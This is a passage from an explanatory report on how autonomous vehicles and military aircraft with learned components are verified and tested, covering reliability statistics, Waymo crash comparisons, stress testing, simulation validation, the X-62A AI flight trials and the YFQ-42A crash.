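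A probabilistic model allows for some errors by the network. Suppose the network misses a person in 2 per cent of frames, and the truck can stop if the network detects the person in any one of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. But if the network misses this mechanic because he is kneeling, it will probably miss him in all ten frames, and the chance of failure could be close to 2 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how errors cluster, which engineers have to learn from data. Seshia and colleagues warn that learned probabilities are only estimates, and that verifiers should carry the uncertainty through to the result.

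### What the Assured Autonomy programme demonstrated

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a programme called Assured Autonomy to provide assurance for systems with learned parts, both at design time and in operation. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first phase, in which research teams spent 18 months developing methods and tried them on three kinds of vehicle:

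- With Boeing, researchers used a small test aircraft that taxied along an airfield. Their software detected an obstacle and steered round it, and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera.
- HRL Laboratories worked with the Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. The team combined computer-checked proofs about models of the learned parts with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from those models. The vehicle used a verified method to separate ground from obstacles in its laser-scanner data.
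- Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map.

The undersea vehicle used much less time and energy to finish its task than before. DARPA did not report how many runs the teams made or how many failed, and the programme manager said important work remained before anyone could use the technologies in the real world.

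None of this proved that a whole vehicle was safe. The taxiing demonstration relied on detecting problems and responding to them, and *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) states that the methods of the time could not verify or certify aircraft systems with learned components.

Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues at Vanderbilt also worked on emergency braking in a simulator, as described in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained the network in light rain and built a detector for images unlike its training data, which raised few false alarms. But the simulated rain changed only the images, not the car's grip on the road, so a braking system that passed in the simulator could still skid in real rain.

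### Would cheaper proofs change the picture?

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had written a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof in 24 days. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The agents' work also exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

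Labour on this scale could remove some of the obstacles. Agents could redo a controller's proof whenever a developer changed the design, which would make the objection that retraining voids a proof much weaker. They could also prove that the code in the truck matches the model that engineers verified. And they could write better verifiers, as two people with an AI coding tool have already done.

But the group theorem is an unusually favourable case. "The theorem itself is quite simple", as Scientific American (2015) put it, although its proof is gigantic. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (Van Doorn, 2019) gives a formal statement that begins in a few lines and relies on a library of definitions. Mathematicians agree on what a finite simple group is, and the definition does not depend on physical conditions such as the weather. For the truck, the hard part is stating what should be proved. An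 agent could draft a thousand specifications, but someone who knows the depot would still have to notice if they all assumed that the people there were standing adults.

A proof checker also accepts whatever assumptions people give it. Van Doorn's library openly included an axiom that let the computer accept any theorem without a proof, so that its authors could state results before anyone had formalised the arguments. A mistaken assumption about the truck would be harder to spot. If an engineer entered its braking rate as 50 m/s² instead of 5, the checker would accept a proof that the truck stops from 10 metres per second within one metre. A brake test would expose the error, even though the proof would still pass if checked again.

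## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

Testers can find a wrong braking rate in an afternoon, because every stop gives a measurement. The rate of serious accidents is much harder to measure, because a safe truck hardly ever has one. Testers mostly see hours in which nothing goes wrong, and they have to work out how many of those hours are enough to show that the truck is safe.

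### Counting failure-free hours

Suppose the army plans to run 50 supply trucks for 2,000 hours each per year, and the road authority will accept at most one serious failure per million hours. The fleet would drive 100,000 hours a year, so the limit would allow one serious failure every ten years.

If a truck has serious failures at a constant rate of r per hour, its chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. A truck exactly at the limit of one serious failure per million hours would have a 37 per cent chance of completing a million hours without one, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a truck is within the limit.

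To get stronger evidence, testers choose a confidence level C, often 95 per cent. They then make the test long enough that a truck at the limit would have only a 1 − C chance of passing. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

t = −ln(1 − C) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the trucks need 3.0 million failure-free hours, which would take the fleet 30 years. If one serious failure occurs during the test, the testers have to solve e^(−rt)(1 + rt) = 0.05 instead. That raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 47 years.

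"95 per cent confidence" means that a truck over the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the truck meets the limit. A truck that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that is twice as safe as the limit requires has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3.0 million hours without a serious failure, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance.

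### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which won't hold if the brakes wear or the developer changes the software. It also assumes that failures are independent. If 50 trucks with identical software pass the same parked trailer every day, the thousandth pass adds little to what the first few showed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considered assessors who doubt that successive miles are independent and found that even more testing is needed after consecutive failures.

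The test conditions must also match the conditions of use. A truck tested mostly in dry daylight could stay within the limit during the test but exceed it at a depot where half the runs are in rain at dusk. Its network would also detect a smaller share of people there.

Poor records can also make the calculation unreliable. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a wrong decision without recording its type. In the truck's case, such a log would not show whether the truck had braked for a shadow or failed to brake for a mechanic. They found that assessors who made cautious allowances for the missing detail could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

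### When the test would take a million years

Some requirements are far stricter than the truck's. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average it would run for 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

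Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. At ten inputs a second, finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

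In a related argument, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that if assessors know nothing useful about a system beforehand, and it then runs for t hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours. This follows if every failure rate is equally likely at the start. Averaged over all rates, the chance of surviving t hours is proportional to 1/t and the chance of surviving 2t hours to 1/(2t), so half the systems that survive the first period survive the second. By this reasoning, 3.0 million hours without failure would give the truck an even chance of completing the next 3.0 million.

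Testing can still show that a system meets a modest requirement. If the battalion wants the truck to miss fewer than one delivery in 1,000, about 3,000 successful deliveries in a row would be enough. Fifty trucks making two deliveries a day could complete them in a month.

Road deaths fall between these extremes. RAND, an American research organisation, applied the failure-free formula to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. If some deaths occurred during testing, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that its death rate was 20 per cent lower.

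### Using what assessors already know

The formula ignores everything assessors knew before the test, such as a proof that the truck's emergency-stop software works. In Bayesian methods, the assessor uses that knowledge to give each possible failure rate a probability, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. But when a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may be more optimistic than anyone intended.

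Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a conservative form of Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the truck meets its design goal. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit this belief.

Suppose the truck's design goal is one serious failure per 100 million hours, a hundred times better than the limit. In the worst case, the assessor's remaining 10 per cent of doubt all falls on trucks just over the limit. Much worse trucks would probably reveal themselves by failing, but one just over the limit can easily pass for a good one. The odds in the truck's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent:

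9 × e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸)t) = 19

This gives t ≈ 755,000 hours, or seven and a half years for the fleet. An assessor who was only 10 per cent confident would start at odds of 1 to 9 and need 5.2 million hours, or 52 years. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. An assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, rather than RAND's 275 million, but one with 10 per cent confidence would need 476 million.

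The developer and the road authority could therefore accept the same method and still disagree by decades about how much testing is needed. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on simulation, verification of simple safety subsystems and how similar systems have performed. That is reasonable for an established type of equipment, but an initial confidence of 90 per cent would be hard to defend for a new kind of truck with few predecessors.

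The method also requires much more testing after a failure. Suppose the assessor also assumes that, because tyres burst, even the best possible truck would average one serious failure every 10 billion hours. A single failure in testing would then raise the requirement from 755,000 hours to about 10 million. The increase is large because the least favourable prior now puts the assessor's 90 per cent confidence on almost perfect trucks, and a failure is strong evidence that this truck isn't one of them. If the assessor put the best possible rate at one in a billion hours instead, the total would be 7.7 million, but the assessor would have to justify that rate as well.

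### What an update does to old hours

Strictly, the test starts again whenever the system changes. If the developer updated the software every month, the fleet would drive only about 8,300 hours on each version. Even with no serious failures, those hours would support a claim of no better than one serious failure per 2,800 hours. The earlier hours could still count if the update only changed the colours on the control screen, but it would be reckless to count them all after a change to the network.

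Zhao and colleagues calculated a middle course. In their example, an older version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The amount of new driving depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Certain | None |
| 99 per cent | 19 million |
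| 80 per cent | 170 million |

If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. Testing of the old version began with 90 per cent confidence that it met a demanding goal. More driving by the old version cannot remove the 20 per cent doubt about the change. An assessor with good independent reasons to be 90 per cent confident in the new version could do better by assessing it afresh.

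The same calculation applies when a vehicle moves to a new area or season. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under their assumptions, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario added less evidence about summer safety.

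Test hours from before a change are most useful when engineers can show that the change did not affect what those hours tested. If the developer retrains the truck's network to recognise kneeling mechanics, the old runs are still good evidence about the brakes and about how often people step into the truck's path, but poor evidence that the retrained network still recognises cyclists. If the truck moves from a fenced depot to a road with children on it, the developer cannot reasonably claim that the conditions are no worse than before.

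### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest body of road evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows are rounded and follow from its published percentages:

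| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

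Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction in rear-end crashes may be smaller because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The three serious crashes observed are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. For crashes with any injury, the interval is about 79 to 85 per cent. Both intervals are calculated as if the human figure were exact, so they leave out any error in the comparison.

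The comparison group is all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot yet adjust for the time of day. It also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers, because an estimated 32 per cent of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without this increase, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, so underreporting cannot explain most of the difference.

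The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and tired people, and some drive old cars. This comparison is right for judging the effect on road safety today, but a battalion whose drivers are sober and well trained would need a stricter one. Limiting the comparison to newer cars seems to make little difference. In insurance data over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

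The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which driverless crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they counted 64.

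Even this analysis relied on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator, and it considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's results on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method can't show how often any company's cars crash.

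Analysts have also objected that the record covers only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The record combines all of Waymo's software releases, which is reasonable for measuring their overall effect but leaves the safety of the latest one uncertain. Human drivers would have about 0.6 serious-injury crashes over 3 million miles, so a new release that was only as safe as they are would have a 53 per cent chance of having none over that distance. A release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo evaluates each release separately before putting it on the road.

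Waymo's total mileage is now almost equal to RAND's 275 million miles, but this does not establish how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure assumes that the system does not change and that there are no deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

### Why armed forces cannot gather the same evidence in wartime

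Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because its cars drive millions of miles a week in cities where the police record other people's crashes. An army can't collect data on an autonomous truck this way in wartime, because wars are rare. The truck's failure rate will not stay constant either, since wars differ in terrain and weapons and an enemy who finds a weakness will exploit it. There may also be no reliable record of how far soldiers drove under fire, or how often they crashed, to compare with the truck's record.

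The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 illustrate how much testing a system may need. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the software mistook fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, testers would have needed about 30,000 flights without a mistake. There were that many flights during the war, but the tests before it had included only tens of passes by live aircraft.

Peacetime test organisations are far too small to make up the difference. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing flies just over 1,900 test missions a year. Even if every mission tested the same system and it never failed, the results would only support a claim that it fails no more than about once in 630 missions, and only in the conditions in which the wing flew.

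The National Academies are also certain that AI models will encounter conditions in service that were missing from their training data. Commercial developers handle this by continuously collecting data from their vehicles, retraining the model centrally and sending out updates. That usually requires a fast, constant data connection, which forward units often won't have in a conflict. The National Academies therefore expect that some units will have to retrain and retest models in the field. If ten transport battalions each did this for their trucks, the army would have ten different versions of the model, each with very few hours of driving.

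## How do testers choose their tests, and when can simulation replace the field?

If each version of the truck's model gets only a few hours of driving, testers have to pick the runs that reveal the most.

Testers start from the operating envelope, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the supply truck, these might include light, weather, road surface, load, glare, and what the people nearby are wearing and doing. With ten conditions and four values for each (for light, these could be noon, dusk, moonlight and floodlight), there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten minutes a run, one truck working day and night would need about 20 years to try them all.

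### Covering every pair

Many failures need only one or two conditions to coincide. A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. With three conditions of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight. The last column gives invented results, the distance at which the truck's network first detects the person:

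| Test | Light | Weather | Person | Detected at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Standing | 40 m |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Kneeling | 28 m |
| 3 | Dusk | Dry | Kneeling | 26 m |
| 4 | Dusk | Rain | Standing | 30 m |

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 in all. Each test covers 45 of them, so testers need at least 16 tests. A set of 28 is enough, and the truck could finish it in five hours.

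Such an array can miss three-way combinations. In the table, none of the four tests has a person kneeling in the rain at dusk. With ten conditions, 28 tests can include at most 44 per cent of the three-way combinations, and covering them all takes at least 64 tests and usually more.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical failure. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger between 70 and 97 per cent of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure required more than six. These systems ran ordinary software, whereas a neural network may fail because of a mixture of shadow, texture and posture that testers would not think to list as conditions. Covering arrays can also miss failures that depend on the order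 of events, on values between those tested, or on chance, since a truck that stops in one test may not stop when the same test is repeated.

Designed experiments use similar lists of tests to measure how much each condition matters. In the table, the average detection distance is 34 metres by day and 28 at dusk, so dusk reduces it by 6 metres. By the same method, rain reduces it by 4 metres and kneeling by 8. All four runs contribute to each estimate, so testers learn more than they would by changing one condition at a time.

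If the three effects add up, the network should detect a person kneeling in the rain at dusk at 40 − 6 − 4 − 8 = 22 metres. The truck needs 20 metres to stop on a wet road, so it would stop with 2 metres to spare. But the effects may interact. If a wet, kneeling mechanic looks like a tarpaulin in poor light, the network might detect him at only 5 metres. Testers also cannot use the four tests to separate the effect of kneeling from a joint effect of light and weather.

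US defence regulations require testers to use scientific techniques of this kind, according to the Department of Defense. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that these techniques cannot guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system, because it has too many possible states and responds too irregularly. The two positions are compatible. A designed experiment is an efficient way to find out that dusk is a problem, but testers would be wrong to treat the 22-metre prediction as a test result.

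### Searching for failures

Testers who already suspect a weakness can use each result to choose the next test. In a boundary search, they look for the point where success turns into failure. If the network detects a kneeling mechanic at 1,000 lux (a unit of illumination) but not in darkness, they try 500 lux, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. Ten runs narrow the range to about 1 lux. The method assumes there is only one boundary. If the network also fails in low sun at 600 lux, they may never test near that value.

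The Department of Defense advises testers to use large batches of cheap tests to find the boundaries between conditions where a system passes and conditions where it fails. Expensive tests are more useful near these boundaries, because a run that the system is certain to pass or fail provides little evidence.

In adversarial testing, a person or program changes the scene to make the system fail. A program could move a simulated mechanic, add glare or delay a camera frame, and keep whichever changes bring the truck closer to a collision. Without constraints, the program may produce unrealistic scenes, such as a mechanic dropping from a roof just in front of the truck.

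Adaptive stress testing rewards a search program for causing a failure and penalises it for each unlikely event it uses. If one route to a collision needs three independent events, each with a 1-in-100 chance, the route has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. A route that needs a single 1-in-10,000 event is a hundred times more likely, so it receives a smaller penalty. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and used it to find simulated near-collisions that ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, failed to prevent.

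### Turning hard tests into a failure rate

A search that finds 50 truck collisions gives engineers 50 things to fix, but it doesn't show how often the truck would crash in normal use. Testers can estimate that rate with importance sampling, which involves testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal use, then weighting the results to correct for the difference.

For example, suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a person kneeling in the rain at dusk, and the truck hits the person in a tenth of those encounters and in no others. Its true collision rate is then one per 100,000 encounters. If testers simulated encounters at their natural frequency, they would need about 10 million of them to estimate that rate with a standard error equal to 10 per cent of the rate.

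Now they make half the encounters hard. In 2,000 simulations, about 1,000 are hard and 100 end in a collision, a raw rate of 5 per cent. Each collision must count for less because hard encounters are much rarer in reality. To correct for this, they multiply the raw rate by the natural frequency of hard encounters divided by their frequency in the test, or 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. This gives one collision per 100,000 encounters, which is the correct rate. About 1,900 simulations now give the same precision as 10 million did before, a speed-up of roughly 5,000 times.

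Real experiments have achieved similar gains. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained simulated drivers on records of real traffic. These drivers behaved normally most of the time but made a dangerous move when it was likely to matter, and the researchers corrected the results for how rare such moves are. They then drove a real automated car around test tracks while feeding it the simulated traffic as if those vehicles were on the track. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

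The correction is accurate only if the natural frequencies behind it are accurate. If people kneel in the rain at dusk in one encounter in 1,000, rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the truck's collision rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error. The method also won't reliably find a danger that nobody suspected. If the truck also had a collision in one of every 50,000 easy encounters, its true rate would be three times as high, but 1,000 easy simulations would have only a 2 per cent chance of including such a collision.

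Records of ordinary traffic can show how often different situations occur on a public road. Sparrow and colleagues expect these frequencies to be unknown for most military autonomous systems, even without an enemy. An enemy could also make a rare situation common.

### Judging a decision with no single right answer

Many decisions are harder to score than a collision. If a pallet is in the truck's lane with a mechanic standing next to it, the truck could wait, call the soldier in the control room or steer round them. Good drivers would disagree about which is best. Testers can rule out clearly unacceptable choices, such as passing within a metre of the mechanic, and compare the others by their results over many simulated repeats. They could also ask experienced drivers to rate the choices without telling them whether a person or a machine made each one.

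The result of a single run can be misleading. If the truck drives straight at the mechanic and he jumps clear, the delivery arrives on time and nobody is hurt, but the decision was still terrible.

Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to record what happens inside the system. They divide a decision into perception, reasoning and selection, and point out that the same bad behaviour can come from any of the three. If the truck passes half a metre from the mechanic, its internal records might show one of these:

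| What the record shows | Fault | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The truck's map of its surroundings has no mechanic in it | Perception | More training images or a better camera |
| The mechanic is on the map, but the truck predicted he would walk away | Reasoning | A better model of how people move |
| The truck predicted he might step into its path, but ranked punctuality higher | Selection | A change in how it ranks its options |

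Without the record, engineers might spend months collecting images of mechanics even though the truck had detected the mechanic correctly. A 2018 collision in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, shows the value of such records. Sparrow and colleagues use it as an example, but they wrote before the investigation ended. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car had detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The car kept changing its classification of her, and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier movements. An investigator who knew only that the car hadn't braked in time might have blamed its sensors.

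This kind of recording is difficult. Military vehicles have little space, power or weight allowance to spare for the equipment. A single network that turns images directly into steering may have no separate stages to record, and Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that the divisions between stages are not always clean. When people and machines share a decision, testers also need to know what the people saw and thought. In 2018 Sparrow and colleagues called instrumentation an open challenge. By 2025 the Department of Defense included "cognitive instrumentation" among its recommended methods, though it does not claim that its methods are sufficient.

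### From the mission to the field

The department recommends combining these methods in an end-to-end process, because no single one provides enough evidence. Testers join at the requirements stage and help break the mission down into the decisions the system must make, the knowledge each decision requires and the criteria for judging it. For the truck, "deliver supplies to the gate" includes deciding whether to brake, which requires knowing where people are and how fast they are moving. Testers might judge that decision by how far from people the truck stops.

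They then test small parts before large ones, and replace more and more of the simulation with real things:

| Stage | What is real | What it could show about the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests | The network and recorded images | How often it misses kneeling people |
| Fast simulation | The driving software | Which of a vast number of scenes end in a collision |
| Processor in the loop | The truck's own computer as well | Whether it brakes in time when the computer is busy |
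| Operator in the loop | The soldier as well | Whether the soldier steps in when necessary |
| Surrogate platform | The software, on a different vehicle | How it copes with real roads before the truck is ready |
| Mixed live and virtual | The truck on a track, with simulated people | Whether the real brakes respond to a simulated emergency |
| Closed-track trials | The truck and dummies | How far it travels before stopping on wet concrete |
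| Operational tests | The truck, the soldiers and the depot | Whether supplies arrive and the soldiers can work with it |

The order reflects a trade-off between covering many situations and representing each one accurately. Fast simulation can run trillions of scenarios, enough to try nearly a million variations of each of the truck's 1,048,576 combinations, but only because it simplifies each scenario. Operational tests simplify the least, but they are too slow and expensive to cover more than a handful of scenarios.

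The department alternates between simulated and realistic tests. Testers run large batches of simulations to find the most informative conditions, repeat those under realistic conditions and compare the results. A mismatch usually means the simulation is wrong, so they correct it, rerun the earlier tests and then widen the scope. The department expects this to cost less than fixing faults later, which is plausible but would depend on how often testers have to start again after the realistic tests.

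Parts that work correctly on their own may not work correctly together, either. Two trucks that each give way correctly might meet in a narrow lane and wait for each other indefinitely, and testers would discover this only by running them together.

### How a simulator's errors mislead

To validate a simulator, testers run the same cases in the simulator and in reality and compare the results. They should use new cases, because engineers may have adjusted the simulator to match earlier ones. The comparison covers only the conditions tested, so a simulator that predicts stopping distances well on dry concrete may be badly wrong on ice.

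Testers also need to compare the parts separately, since two errors can cancel out. On a wet road, the real truck might detect a dummy at 25 metres and need 20 metres to stop, which leaves 5 metres to spare. The simulated rain is too thick, so the simulated truck detects the dummy at only 15 metres. But the simulation also leaves out the loss of grip on wet roads, so its truck stops in 10 metres. It too has 5 metres to spare, and the results appear to match. If a mechanic steps out 12 metres ahead, the simulated truck stops with 2 metres to spare, while the real one hits him at 6.3 metres per second.

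Simulator errors are more dangerous when the system also learned to drive in the simulator, because it may learn to depend on them. For example, a truck trained in a simulator where it never skids may not learn to brake early. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about aircraft, for which real data are scarce, expensive and often classified. More of what an agent learns carries over to real flight if the simulation matches it closely, including the sensors and weapons.

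Simulation can replace only some field testing. It is excellent for finding faults, since engineers can check each one on the track, and for estimating performance between conditions where its results have been compared with real ones. It is much weaker as proof that serious failures are rare. To check a simulated rate of one collision per million hours directly, testers would have to drive the millions of hours that the simulator was supposed to save. Instead, they have to check the quantities the simulation relies on, such as braking and detection distances, and argue that it leaves out nothing important.

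### The X-62A: from simulated dogfights to real ones

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. It serves as a surrogate platform for autonomy software, and a safety pilot on board can switch the software off.

In August 2020, AI agents in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Teams had to go through software simulation and then simulation with real hardware before they could fly on the X-62A, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

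In December 2022, four organisations flew their agents on the X-62A over several days, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that using this aircraft let the programme skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft and save a year or more. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say how large they were, so outsiders can't tell how well the simulator predicted the flights.

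Defense News (2024) reported that the aircraft made 21 test flights between then and September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The agents practised defensive manoeuvres first, then flew nose-to-nose dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

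Officials would not tell Defense News how often the AI won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely, and the flights are good evidence of that. They are weak evidence that the agents are reliable, because the team changed nearly 4,800 lines of code per flight on average, so no version can have flown much. Even 21 faultless flights by a single version would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

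The testing was partly intended to allow rapid changes to the agents. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety system with letting a team test an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

As of May 2025, the X-62A couldn't test agents with real sensors, against uncooperative opponents or on missions other than air-to-air combat, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. The Air Force announced a new radar and other upgrades that December, Defense News (2025) reported.

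In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a T-38 jet, and completed 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel campaign in which testers installed another company's agent and tried stricter rules to keep the AI within limits set by its users. The radar, more computing power and modern data links are due in the next phase. Neither account mentions failed intercepts, so a success rate can't be calculated.

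### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force intends to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The first prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October, according to Military Times (2025).

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. After a joint investigation with the Air Force, the company corrected the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One (2026).

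General Atomics' president said the company's standard autopilot had completed nearly 700,000 sorties, but on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The new autopilot, designed for fighter-like turns, had made about 43 flights. One crash in 43 flights is compatible with a long-run crash rate of anywhere from one in 1,700 to one in eight, and the standard autopilot's sorties do little to narrow that range. A simulator might not have exposed the fault either, because the simulated aircraft would have flown perfectly if the simulator had used the same wrong weight as the autopilot.

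Less than a month after flights resumed, the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies, four months ahead of schedule according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* put the order at no fewer than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* noted that the Air Force was still running a competition for the software that would control the aircraft. It had therefore committed to the airframes before choosing the part whose behaviour is hardest to test. Flights with one company's software will provide good evidence about the engines and wings, but much less about how the aircraft would behave with another company's.

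Weapons testing followed the same progression from simulation to reality. The YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles to check its handling, and testers then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The aircraft then fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, Air Force Times reported in July in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). General Dale White said moving to a live release allowed the programme to "validate our digital integration models with actual data", according to Air Force Times. The YFQ-42A has since fired the same type of missile at a digital target from its internal weapons bay, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis,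 2026).

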